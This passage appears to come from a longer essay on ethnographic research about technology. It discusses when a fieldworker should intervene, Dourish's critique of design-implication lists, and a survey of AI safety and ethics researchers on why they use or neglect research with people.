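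Whether the observer should intervene depends partly on the research question. If she wants to know how teams normally lose metrics, she should keep quiet for as long as she decently can, but she may learn more about what stops a team from keeping them by making suggestions. She can do both if she watches first, writes down what she expects the team to do, and then logs each suggestion with its date and the response. A second researcher who played no part in the suggestions could judge whether anything had changed.

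Preventing harm sometimes matters more than protecting the study. If a researcher learned that the company's system was about to give hundreds of pupils the wrong marks, she could hardly justify staying silent. Before the fieldwork begins, she should agree with the company on what she will report and to whom.

### Dourish's objection to lists of implications

Ethnographic papers about technology often end with a list of recommendations for designers. In *Implications for Design* (2006), Paul Dourish, a computer scientist who draws heavily on anthropology, objected to judging the fieldwork by this list. He argued that doing so reduces ethnography to a way of collecting facts about users and neglects the analysis, which is often its main contribution. This standard also assumes that every study should lead to a new or better system, although a fieldworker might reasonably conclude that people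 don't need one. Dourish thought ethnography could still help design by changing how designers understand a setting, even if nobody can turn that understanding into a feature.

The migraine project illustrates his point. The 166 questions would make a good list of design implications, but Forsythe's argument that the system favored the neurologists' perspective would be hard to write as a bullet point, and it is missing from the builders' 1998 account.

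Researchers closer to design have replied in different ways. In *Ethnography Considered Harmful* (2009), Andy Crabtree and colleagues criticised a turn towards broad cultural interpretation and argued that detailed studies of how people do their work serve designers better. For *Generating Implications for Design through Design Research* (2014), Corina Sas and colleagues interviewed twelve experienced design researchers. They found a wider range of implications than ethnographic papers usually describe, and looked for ways to make them more useful in practice.

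The designers have a strong practical argument. A team with a release date will build something anyway, and if the fieldworker won't say what her findings mean for it, someone who knows the setting less well will have to guess. Dourish seems right that a list of recommendations is a poor measure of fieldwork. But a fieldworker who wants to influence a system should work out at least one recommendation in full, with its rival explanations, so that developers can challenge the reasoning instead of taking it on trust.

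### Why AI safety and ethics researchers use or ignore such evidence

Even a well-argued recommendation may be ignored. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about the value of research with people. They defined such research as collecting data directly from people by any method, from experiments to fieldwork, and were mainly interested in how AI affects people. The study is therefore only indirect evidence of how the field would receive an ethnography of a development team.

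Respondents from every discipline said they would value doing more research with people than they currently did. They also rated how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, including human extinction and the loss of skills. When a risk was serious and current, researchers from sociotechnical fields rated methods involving people 0.74 points above other methods, such as automated benchmarks. This gap was 0.32 points smaller for technical researchers, 0.38 smaller for less serious risks and 0.33 smaller for future ones. Together, these estimates imply that technical researchers would still rate methods involving people 0.42 points above the alternatives for a serious current risk, but 0.29 points below them for a less serious future one.

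Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by funding at 2.3. Doubts about whether the methods were useful or robust scored only 1.2. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than a thousand dollars, while another had to give up a study of people working with AI that would have cost 300,000. Many researchers seem to avoid such work mainly because it is slow and expensive, though some may not have wanted to admit that they don't respect a colleague's methods.

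In the interviews, some participants had good reasons to doubt the methods, such as studies with weak controls or questionable measures of trust. Others knew little about qualitative research, and one technical researcher thought its evidence was perhaps "easier to manipulate" than numbers. Status mattered too. A woman in a theoretical research group avoided studies with people because she feared that colleagues would dismiss her work as "woman" research, and a doctoral student planned to work their real interests into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research to their supervisor.

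Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers include people only to make a study look valid. Efforts to apply findings to design carry the same risk. A company could hold one workshop with teachers, change nothing, and report that it had designed its system with experts.

The sample probably makes the field look more welcoming than it is. The researchers recruited mainly through one interdisciplinary conference, and also through social media and searches for authors. About 71 per cent of survey respondents worked in universities, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. People who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in research with people, and six had done it themselves. Bo and colleagues think the true differences between disciplines are larger than they measured, because sceptics were less likely to take part. This is plausible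 if most of the missing sceptics are technical researchers, but the survey can't show who stayed away.

The survey also can't show what researchers do when they receive such evidence. An experiment could come closer by giving reviewers the same conclusion about a system, supported by either fieldwork or a benchmark, and asking whether they would delay the system's release.
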